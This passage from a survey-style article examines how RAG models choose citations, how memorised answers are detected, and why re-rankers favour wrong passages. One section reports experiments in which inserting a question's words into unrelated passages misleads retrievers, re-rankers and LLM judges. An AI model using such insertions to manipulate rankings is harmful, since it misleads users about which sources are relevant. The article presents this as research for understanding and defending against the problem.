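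In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control in which they added nothing to the passage. They used Qwen2.5-7B and required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original citation. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

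For passages that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited, this happened with 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The model cited unrelated passages with nothing added in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the added words caused almost all of the effect in that version of the test.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. The model cited all of them somewhere in its answer before the change and 79% to 90% of them after it, so the overall rate fell. Without the earlier figure, the later one would look like a very strong effect.

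Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None followed the added words significantly less often than the original model did. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is possible.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of such citations inside Llama-3.1 8B. They gave the model each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

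They then used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Here the output was the choice between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. With $d$ for the difference between the model's raw scores for those two tokens, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

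Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one attention head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises $d$ from −2 to 1, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the copied output restores half of the lost preference for citing.

The question is identical in both runs, but the vector at the name in it, "Uganda", differs because the model has already read a document that either mentions Uganda or does not. Swapping this one vector between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The signal then passes through many heads and feed-forward networks in the middle layers. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any one head brought back only 10% to 30%, so it seems that several conditions have to hold before the model cites.

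If the model cited a document because it took the answer from it, the vector at the answer token, "Kampala", should be central to the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found that it was not among the most decisive factors, although signals from earlier layers come together at that position just before the model writes the citation bracket. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside answering and relies heavily on matching names.

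The study's design makes this conclusion less certain. The relevant document contains both the name and the answer, and the irrelevant one apparently contains neither, so matching the name is enough to tell them apart. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They studied only one model and short, single-fact questions.

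The components they found partly control citations. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations on these simple questions. On HotpotQA, the same change raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so citing several documents depends mostly on other parts of the model.

### Replacing a fact in the passages

Adding words to a passage tests the citation, but Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer itself comes from. They had a model answer a question from five passages and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. A program replaced that number with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles, and the model answered again. They labeled the answer as coming from the passages if it now gave the false value, and from memory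 if it repeated the original.

One question was "When did the Seljuk Empire begin and end?" The program replaced the founding year, 1037, with 1866 in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited passages 1 and 2. Since no passage contained 1037, the answer was labeled as coming from memory. When the program changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model used the false year from the passages, writing that Apple had released the phone on June 29, 1967, and citing two passages.

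The researchers excluded questions that contained the number, and cases where the new answer gave neither value. The table gives the results for six models on ASQA.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, cited | Answers from passages that were cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
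| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models added citations to answers from memory about as often as to answers from the passages, so a citation is almost no help in determining where an answer came from. Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more, perhaps because they store more facts. Model family mattered as much as size, and Llama-3.1 8B relied on memory about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size.

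These percentages depend on how believable the false value is. The program normally shifted dates by 18 to 40 years. With shifts of 2 to 5 years, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.2% to 4.6%, and with shifts of 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3%. The rate was also higher with four worked examples in the prompt (12.6%) than with none (5.4%). Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. A model that rejects an impossible date may still have relied on the passage when the date was right.

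About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's records included objections to the altered information. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model gave the false year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed too high and could be an error. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages because they stated the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

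Three graduate students labeled 120 of this model's answers without seeing the existing labels. Each agreed with those labels 77% to 82% of the time, and their majority verdict agreed 83% of the time (a κ of 0.66). The students agreed with one another slightly less. In 18 of the 20 cases where the majority disagreed with the label, the students attributed the answer to memory, while the researchers had attributed it to the passages. Most of these answers repeated the false value along with an objection to it.

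An earlier round of checking had found a serious error. The program had changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". The researchers had counted such answers as coming from memory. When they also changed the titles and excluded questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### Detecting answers from memory

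Replacing facts is useful for research, but it requires asking every question twice, which is too slow for a working system that needs to detect answers that came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods, both existing and new, on the same labeled answers. AUROC here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages.

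| What the method measures | Methods | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the prediction of the disputed number | Change in entropy, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79, 0.79 |
| How the passages change the prediction of the whole sentence | ConSens, sentence likelihood | 0.70, 0.67 |
| How the answer depends on particular passages | Sufficiency, leave-one-out (two versions), necessity | 0.67, 0.61, 0.62, 0.59 |
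| Whether a passage supports the statement | Entailment model | 0.51 |
| Which source the likelihoods favor | TrustMargin | 0.46 |

The entailment model did no better than guessing, and three others gave similar results. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. That is a good explanation for ordinary passages but not for this experiment, because after the replacement none of the passages cited for answers from memory contained the stated number. A reliable checker should have detected the contradiction, yet for Qwen2.5 7B the entailment scores were higher, on average, for answers from memory. In this test, the checker seems to have failed to detect the wrong number.

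Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time. The version that uses the largest single effect scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. ContextCite, with 64 random ablations per answer, scored 0.51 on the one model tested. When a passage is removed, a second copy or the model's memory can still supply the same answer and hide the passage's influence, as in the earlier example with two copies of the Paris passage. Replacing a fact instead creates a conflict between two values, and the model's answer shows which one it used.

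The best methods look only at the token where the disputed number appears. One measures entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Suppose that, without any passages, a model gives equal probability to eight opening years for the Eiffel Tower, so its entropy is 3 bits. If adding the passages raises the probability of 1889 to 100%, entropy falls to 0, which suggests that the passages supplied the date. If entropy was already 0 without the passages, it doesn't change, which suggests that the date came from the model's memory.

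Measurements taken only with the passages in the prompt were useless for almost every model, because by then the models were confident either way. The researchers did not test methods that read attention or other internal states, which might contain more information.

Even the best methods mostly detect what a model can answer from memory rather than what it used for its answer. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. Among these 220 answers, the entropy method's AUROC dropped from 0.78 to 0.65. In ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory agree, the method can't rely on a contradiction between them.

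Answers from memory are also rare enough that warnings would often be wrong. Even among the most suspicious answers, at most 45% came from memory, so flagging them would mislabel more citations than it corrected. Flagging is worthwhile only if missing an answer from memory is much worse than questioning a sound citation. The system would also have to find the doubtful number itself. When Abbas and colleagues had the detector scan every number in each answer from Qwen2.5 7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

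## Why wrong passages are ranked highly

A wrong passage can rank first because it repeats the question's words, because the gold passage makes little sense on its own, or because of the passages' positions in the prompt. Rankings based on attention can also go wrong when a few tokens receive most of the attention. People can also insert text that raises a passage's rank. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a single error may have more than one cause.

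### Words shared with the question

FEVER includes the false claim that Krzysztof Kieslowski, a Polish director, made "Night of the Living Dead". The gold passage refutes it by naming the real director, George A. Romero. Chen and colleagues compared three rankings of the top 100 BM25 results: the BM25 order, an order that Llama-3.1 8B wrote, and an order that ICR computed from the same model's attention. The table gives the ranks for this claim and for a false claim about a war film.

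| Claim | Passage | BM25 | Written ranking | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kieslowski directed "Night of the Living Dead" | The film itself, by Romero (gold) | 11 | 28 | 1 |
| | "The Scar", a film by Kieslowski | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Balibo" starts in 1995 | The film itself, about events in 1975 (gold) | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| | A Norwegian actor who graduated in 1995 | 26 | 1 | 62 |

Llama ranked the passages in RankGPT's overlapping windows, so the Romero passage, which started at rank 11 and ended at rank 28, must have come 18th of 20 in its window. It therefore never reached the final window, and the model never compared it directly with "The Scar".

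For "Balibo", BM25 ranked the gold passage first, but it fell to 19th in the written ranking. The model apparently ranked the passage about the Norwegian actor higher because it shares the year 1995 with the claim. So a single shared word can mislead a re-ranker even when the passage and the claim have little else in common.

Attention did especially well on false claims. On FEVER, it led the written ranking by 26 points when the evidence contradicted the claim and by 9 when the evidence supported it. On SciFact, the leads were 15 and 5 points. Chen and colleagues point out that refuting passages usually share fewer words with the claim, so a method that relies on shared words tends to miss them.

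Attention makes the same kind of error on DBPedia-Entity, a BEIR dataset of searches for things that have Wikipedia articles. For "Give me all launch pads operated by NASA", it ranked the general article on launch pads first, although it only defines the term. The written ranking put that article 31st. The article on Launch Complex 19, which NASA used for its Gemini flights, came 2nd in the written ranking and 16th by attention. Over the whole dataset, with passages from BM25, attention scored an nDCG@10 of 35.3 and the written ranking 41.4. With passages from ColBERT v2, ranking by attention lowered the score from 44.3 to 40.5.

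Choosing better heads narrows the gap between attention and the written ranking but does not close it. With Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues measured 41.3 for the written ranking on this dataset, 32.8 for attention from all heads and 35.8 for attention from contrastive heads. They also describe a case from FEVER, the false claim that Jeb Bush's mother is Laura Bush. Attention from all heads gave the top rank to an article about Miss Beazley, George W. and Laura Bush's dog.

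### How much shared words matter

Single cases don't show how common the problem is. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, measured it with six re-rankers, including GPT-4o and a commercial model from Cohere. For each question $q$, they took the BM25 score $S$ of the best-matching gold passage and subtracted the score of the best-matching wrong passage:

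$$D = \max_{i \in \text{gold}} S(q, p_i) - \max_{i \notin \text{gold}} S(q, p_i)$$

If BM25 scored the Paris passage 1.5 and the Las Vegas passage 6.0, the separation $D$ would be −4.5. A negative $D$ means that some wrong passage matches the question's words better than any gold passage does.

The table shows how often BGE, an open re-ranker built on Google's Gemma, ranked a gold passage first. LitQA2 contains questions about biology papers, and DRUID contains fact-checked claims with passages from the web.

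| Dataset | Questions with separation below −0.5 | Gold first in these | Gold first in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 31% | 85% |
| LitQA2 | 31% | 47% | 92% |
| DRUID | 20% | 24% | 85% |

On DRUID's low-separation claims, the six re-rankers put a gold passage first in 10% to 34% of cases. A claim in DRUID has four passages on average, two of them gold, so picking one at random would succeed roughly half the time. The re-rankers therefore seem to have systematically scored wrong passages higher than gold ones. Cohere's model did worst, but it had been used to collect DRUID's passages, which probably made the dataset harder for it. Across all DRUID claims, the re-rankers put a gold passage first 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 66% for BM25.

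These figures may overstate the effect of shared words. A gold passage with few of the question's words can be hard to recognize even when no wrong passage has many of them, and the separation measure can't distinguish the two problems. The measure can also miss errors caused by shared words. For the "Balibo" claim, BM25 ranked the gold passage first, so the separation is positive, but a shared year still seems to have misled the model.

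The weak correlation between Llama's errors and BM25 scores on INEX is little evidence against a strong effect of word overlap, because that test compared irrelevant articles only with one another. Hagström and colleagues compared the gold passage with its strongest competitor for the same question, which is closer to the choice a re-ranker faces. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) reports that language models do not simply reproduce lexical rankings. All three results are consistent with a model that usually does more than match words but often fails when the wrong passage matches the question's words better.

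### Where the preference comes from

The preference for shared words probably begins in pretraining. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested it with sets of an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes the meaning. In an invented example, the original is "The black dog is beside the white cat", the paraphrase is "A white cat sits next to a dog that is black", and the distractor is "The white dog is beside the black cat". A model passed if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's.

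Models failed some of these tests at every depth of the network, though less often in the upper layers. Models trained to produce vectors for search almost always passed when the distractor changed a name, but often failed when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or the relation between two things. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next word rewards relying on names and other surface cues, and that later training only partly corrects this.

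Their test concerns sentence vectors, so it is most relevant to dense retrieval. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) likewise describes dense retrievers that rank short passages, early mentions and literal matches above factual evidence. A re-ranker that takes its shortlist from these retrievers therefore starts with many distractors.

### Reducing the effect of shared words

Describing the task in the prompt can improve the ranking. When Hagström and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the claim as a query, it ranked a gold passage first for 73% of DRUID's claims. This rose to 83% when the query asked whether the claim was accurate and named the person who had made it. The same change improved BGE from 73% to 77%. As with the duplicate questions in Quora, the query needed to indicate what kind of passage to retrieve.

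Another option is to train on near misses, which can be necessary in legal search. In an example from *LEXPATH* (Liu, Zhuge and Chen, 2026), the gold article is part of a primary statute and defines an administrative penalty. The top results also mention administrative penalties, but they cover procedures or special conditions and come from regulations with less legal authority.

The LEXPATH system trains a dense retriever to distinguish the right article of law from similar ones, particularly articles with the same or neighboring legal authority or linked to it by citation. It also adds legal terms to the query before a BM25 search. A language model then labels what the query seeks and what each article provides, such as a definition or a procedure, and the re-ranker favors articles whose label matches the query's. On STARD, a set of real requests for legal advice in China, LEXPATH reached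 a Recall@5 of 56.3, compared with 48.9 for the best other method. This gain comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the original error was due to similar wording.

### Passages that make sense only in context

Sometimes a wrong passage ranks above the gold passage because the gold passage lacks information a reader would need to recognize it as the answer. This is common in FiQA, whose passages are answers that people wrote to financial questions online. One user asked how to read bond yield quotes and what "coupon", "price" and "yield" mean. The gold passage starts by describing "the 1 month and 1 year columns", which would puzzle anyone who hasn't seen the question.

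Llama's written ranking put the gold passage 10th, below one about the coupon payments on a ten-year bond, which uses the same vocabulary but doesn't explain the quotes. Ranking by attention put the gold passage first. Chen and colleagues found the strongest attention on phrases such as "price is" and "yield is", where the passage gives its definitions.

In another case, someone wanted suggestions for what to ask Warren Buffett at a shareholder meeting. The gold answer suggested the Syrian refugee situation and its effect on the European Union, which has no obvious link to the question. BM25 ranked this answer 61st, the written ranking put it 22nd, and attention put it 1st. Across all of FiQA, attention scored 38.1 and the written ranking scored 31.5.

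Splitting documents into passages can cause the same problem. One Natural Questions query is about who won the Academy Award for best original musical score. The gold passage is a table with the columns "Year", "Film" and "Nominees", but the award's name appears elsewhere on the page. A paragraph on the award's history matches the query much better, which gives a separation of −4.92.

Adding the page title to each passage restores some of the context. On Natural Questions, this raised how often the gold passage ranked first from 65% to 77% of questions for Cohere's model and from 68% to 78% for the larger of two models from Jina AI. GPT-4o stayed at 85%. On DRUID, where titles came from untidy web pages and were often missing or wrong, no re-ranker gained more than four points.

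Hagström and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write a description of each passage's context. On Natural Questions, adding these descriptions improved the results of the four dedicated re-rankers but lowered GPT-4o's result to 81%. On LitQA2, adding them lowered the results of all six re-rankers. Added context can therefore also make ranking worse, especially for passages that were already clear.

### Position in the prompt

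In listwise re-ranking, a passage's position in the prompt can affect its rank. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, measured how much attention ten language models gave each document while processing the question. Documents at the beginning and end of the list received more attention than those in the middle.

The pattern depends on visible boundaries between documents. It disappeared when Yi and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. Removing these marks is hardly a practical remedy, because the model needs them to tell the documents apart.

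One experiment tested whether position affects answers by giving models two gold documents and one irrelevant document from HotpotQA in all six possible orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the gold documents received the most attention. In some cases it was higher than without the irrelevant document. But changing the order changes both position and attention, so the experiment can't show that attention caused the improvement.

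Chen and colleagues measured the effect on rankings directly by giving Llama-3.1 8B the same passages in different orders. They used MuSiQue and TREC-COVID, a set of questions about COVID-19 research.

| Order of passages in the prompt | TREC-COVID, nDCG@10: written | Attention | MuSiQue, Recall@5: written | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the first search ranked them | 72.6 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
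| Reversed | 72.9 | 72.8 | 50.5 | 55.9 |
| Random (average of five) | 65.6 | 69.8 | 49.8 | 55.6 |

On TREC-COVID, shuffling the passages lowered the written ranking's score by about seven points. Part of this drop may come from losing useful information in the first search's order, which benefits a model that keeps some of that order, rather than from position bias in the strict sense. The attention ranking's score varied by six points depending on the order and was highest when the top results were next to the question, even after calibration. On MuSiQue, order made little difference to either method.

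Position may also have affected some of the results on Natural Questions. Hagström and colleagues cut off each Wikipedia page after the gold passage. If GPT-4o read the passages in page order, the gold one always came last, which may have helped the model reach 85%.

A re-ranker can average its rankings over several random orders of the passages, but Wang and colleagues note that each extra order adds running time. After training with their method, Qwen3-4B moved 57.4% of the relevant passages in the middle half of the BM25 list into the top quarter, but only 14.2% of the irrelevant ones.

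Yi and colleagues try to use the bias to make a model's answers more accurate. They measure the model's attention to each position on a few hundred sample prompts, then place the most relevant document where attention is highest. In one comparison, this raised accuracy over random order from 39.5 to 42.2 for Mistral 7B and from 44.8 to 46.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. For InternLM3 8B, listing the documents from most to least relevant worked better (42.9 against 41.6). The method needs an existing relevance ranking, so it can't correct a re-ranker's mistakes.

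### Attention concentrated on a few tokens

Most of the total ICR score comes from a few tokens in a few passages. Chen and colleagues found that many other passages receive too little attention to be ranked reliably. Calibration subtracts the attention that titles, names and punctuation receive regardless of the question. But the attention that the real question adds is also concentrated, mostly on phrases that resemble the question.

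The method ReAttn, by Tian and colleagues, adjusts the calibrated scores in two ways without further training. It first reduces the scores of tokens that match the question and occur in many of the candidate passages. With $N$ candidates, a matching token $t$ that occurs in $\text{df}(t)$ of them gets the weight

$$w(t) = \frac{\log \frac{N+1}{\text{df}(t)+1}}{\log(N+1)}$$

With 99 candidates, a question word found in only one of them has a weight of 0.85, a word found in 9 has 0.5, and a word found in all 99 has 0. Tokens that don't occur in the question keep their full score.

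In a realistic shortlist for the Eiffel Tower question, nearly every passage would contain "Eiffel" and "Tower", so those words would have almost no weight, while the token "1889" would keep its full score. But a misleading word that is rare in the shortlist also keeps most of its score. If only two of 40 candidates for the Bush claim contained "Laura", its weight would be 0.70, and the article about the dog might stay near the top.

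ReAttn's other adjustment favors passages whose attention is spread over many tokens. It measures the spread by entropy, scaled to run from 0, when one token has the whole score, to 1, when all tokens have equal shares. With $p_{i,j}$ for token $j$'s share of passage $i$'s score and $n_i$ for the number of tokens, the entropy and the resulting weight are

$$E_i = -\frac{\sum_j p_{i,j} \log p_{i,j}}{\log n_i}, \qquad W_i = 1 + E_i - \bar{E}$$

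where $\bar{E}$ is the average entropy of all the passages, weighted by their scores.

Suppose the Las Vegas passage scores 0.12 and the Paris passage scores 0.08, and each has four tokens. The shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 in the Las Vegas passage and equal in the Paris passage. The entropies are 0.42 for Las Vegas and 1 for Paris, with a weighted average of 0.65. Las Vegas gets a weight of 0.77 and a new score of 0.092. Paris, the gold passage, gets a weight of 1.35 and a new score of 0.108, which moves it into first place.

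The same rule could push a gold passage down the ranking, because narrow attention suggests a problem only when it falls on the wrong tokens. If nearly all the attention in the Paris passage fell on "1889", the date the question asks for, its entropy would be low and the passage would lose points.

Tian and colleagues applied ReAttn to ICR and QRHeads on 11 BEIR datasets with three models, and report average gains of 0.7 to 1.1 points. For ICR with Llama-3.1 8B, however, the gain calculated from the individual dataset scores is about 0.4, not the reported 0.8. The improvement is small but consistent across datasets, and each adjustment alone provides part of it. Word weights helped more on collections with many repeated names or terms, and the entropy correction helped more on news articles and other long documents.

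On DBPedia-Entity, ReAttn only slightly narrowed the gap between attention-based rankings and the written ranking. With Llama-3.1 8B, it raised ICR from 36.9 to 37.5 and QRHeads from 37.2 to 38.6, while the written ranking scored 42.9. ReAttn's word weights may be too crude, or common question words may explain only part of attention's poor results. Queries such as the one about launch pads have many correct results, and a method that gives most of its attention to a few passages will struggle to rank all of them well.

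### Inserted text

Adding words to a passage tests their effect more directly, because the rest of the passage stays the same. Tamber and Lin (2025) did this in *Illusions of Relevance* with five dense retrievers, four pointwise re-rankers and two language models acting as relevance judges, using the questions from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning collections.

Re-rankers placed an unrelated passage with the question inserted into it among the top five of 100 results in 2% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the form of the insertion. The retrievers' results also varied widely, from almost no cases to nearly half. GPT-4o, used as a judge, never gave these passages either of the two highest grades. Models that score passages directly therefore seem much easier to mislead with the question's own words than a large model that reads the passage and assigns a grade.

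GPT-4o did worse when Tamber and Lin added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage. It still gave the top grade in about a third to a half of cases, and one of the top two grades in over 90%. Some of these grades are reasonable, because the second-highest grade on the TREC scale, 2, is for an answer buried in other material, which describes such a passage fairly well. The top grade is harder to defend, since it requires a passage dedicated to the question.

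Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Tamber and Lin also trained classifiers to detect inserted text, but these missed some altered passages and raised false alarms. One classifier flagged nearly 13% of the ordinary passages in FiQA, perhaps because of their informal language. When anyone can add to a collection, a high rank is weak evidence that a passage is relevant until someone has read it.

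### Finding the cause in a particular ranking

A top passage counted as wrong may in fact be relevant, which is worth checking before looking for a cause. For the claim about Jeb Bush's mother, BM25 ranked the article on Barbara Bush first. FEVER's labels don't count it as relevant, but Barbara Bush is Jeb Bush's mother, so the article is useful evidence against the claim and the error may be in the annotations.

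If the passage is wrong, changing one thing at a time and ranking again can separate the likely causes.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Replace the question's words in the wrong passage with synonyms | The wrong passage falls |
| Missing context | Add the title or the preceding sentence to the gold passage | The gold passage rises |
| Position | Shuffle the passages several times | Ranks change greatly with the order |
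| Concentrated attention | Leave out the wrong passage's few highest-scoring tokens | The wrong passage falls sharply |
| Inserted text | Delete copies of the question and sentences on other subjects | The altered passage falls |

Some causes can be ruled out immediately. The order of the shortlist can't affect a pointwise re-ranker's scores, and the token test applies only to attention rankings. A passage's BM25 rank is a quick guide to whether it shares words with the query, but the "Balibo" case shows that a low BM25 rank doesn't rule out shared words as the cause.

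As with masking tests, each change needs a control, such as replacing the same number of other words.

The results can also point to several causes at once. Wang and colleagues attribute the high rank of Miss Beazley's article to the match with "Laura Bush", made worse by position bias. Replacing her name in the article with "the first lady" would test the match, and moving the unedited article elsewhere in the prompt would test position bias. If the article fell in rank in both tests, both explanations would hold.
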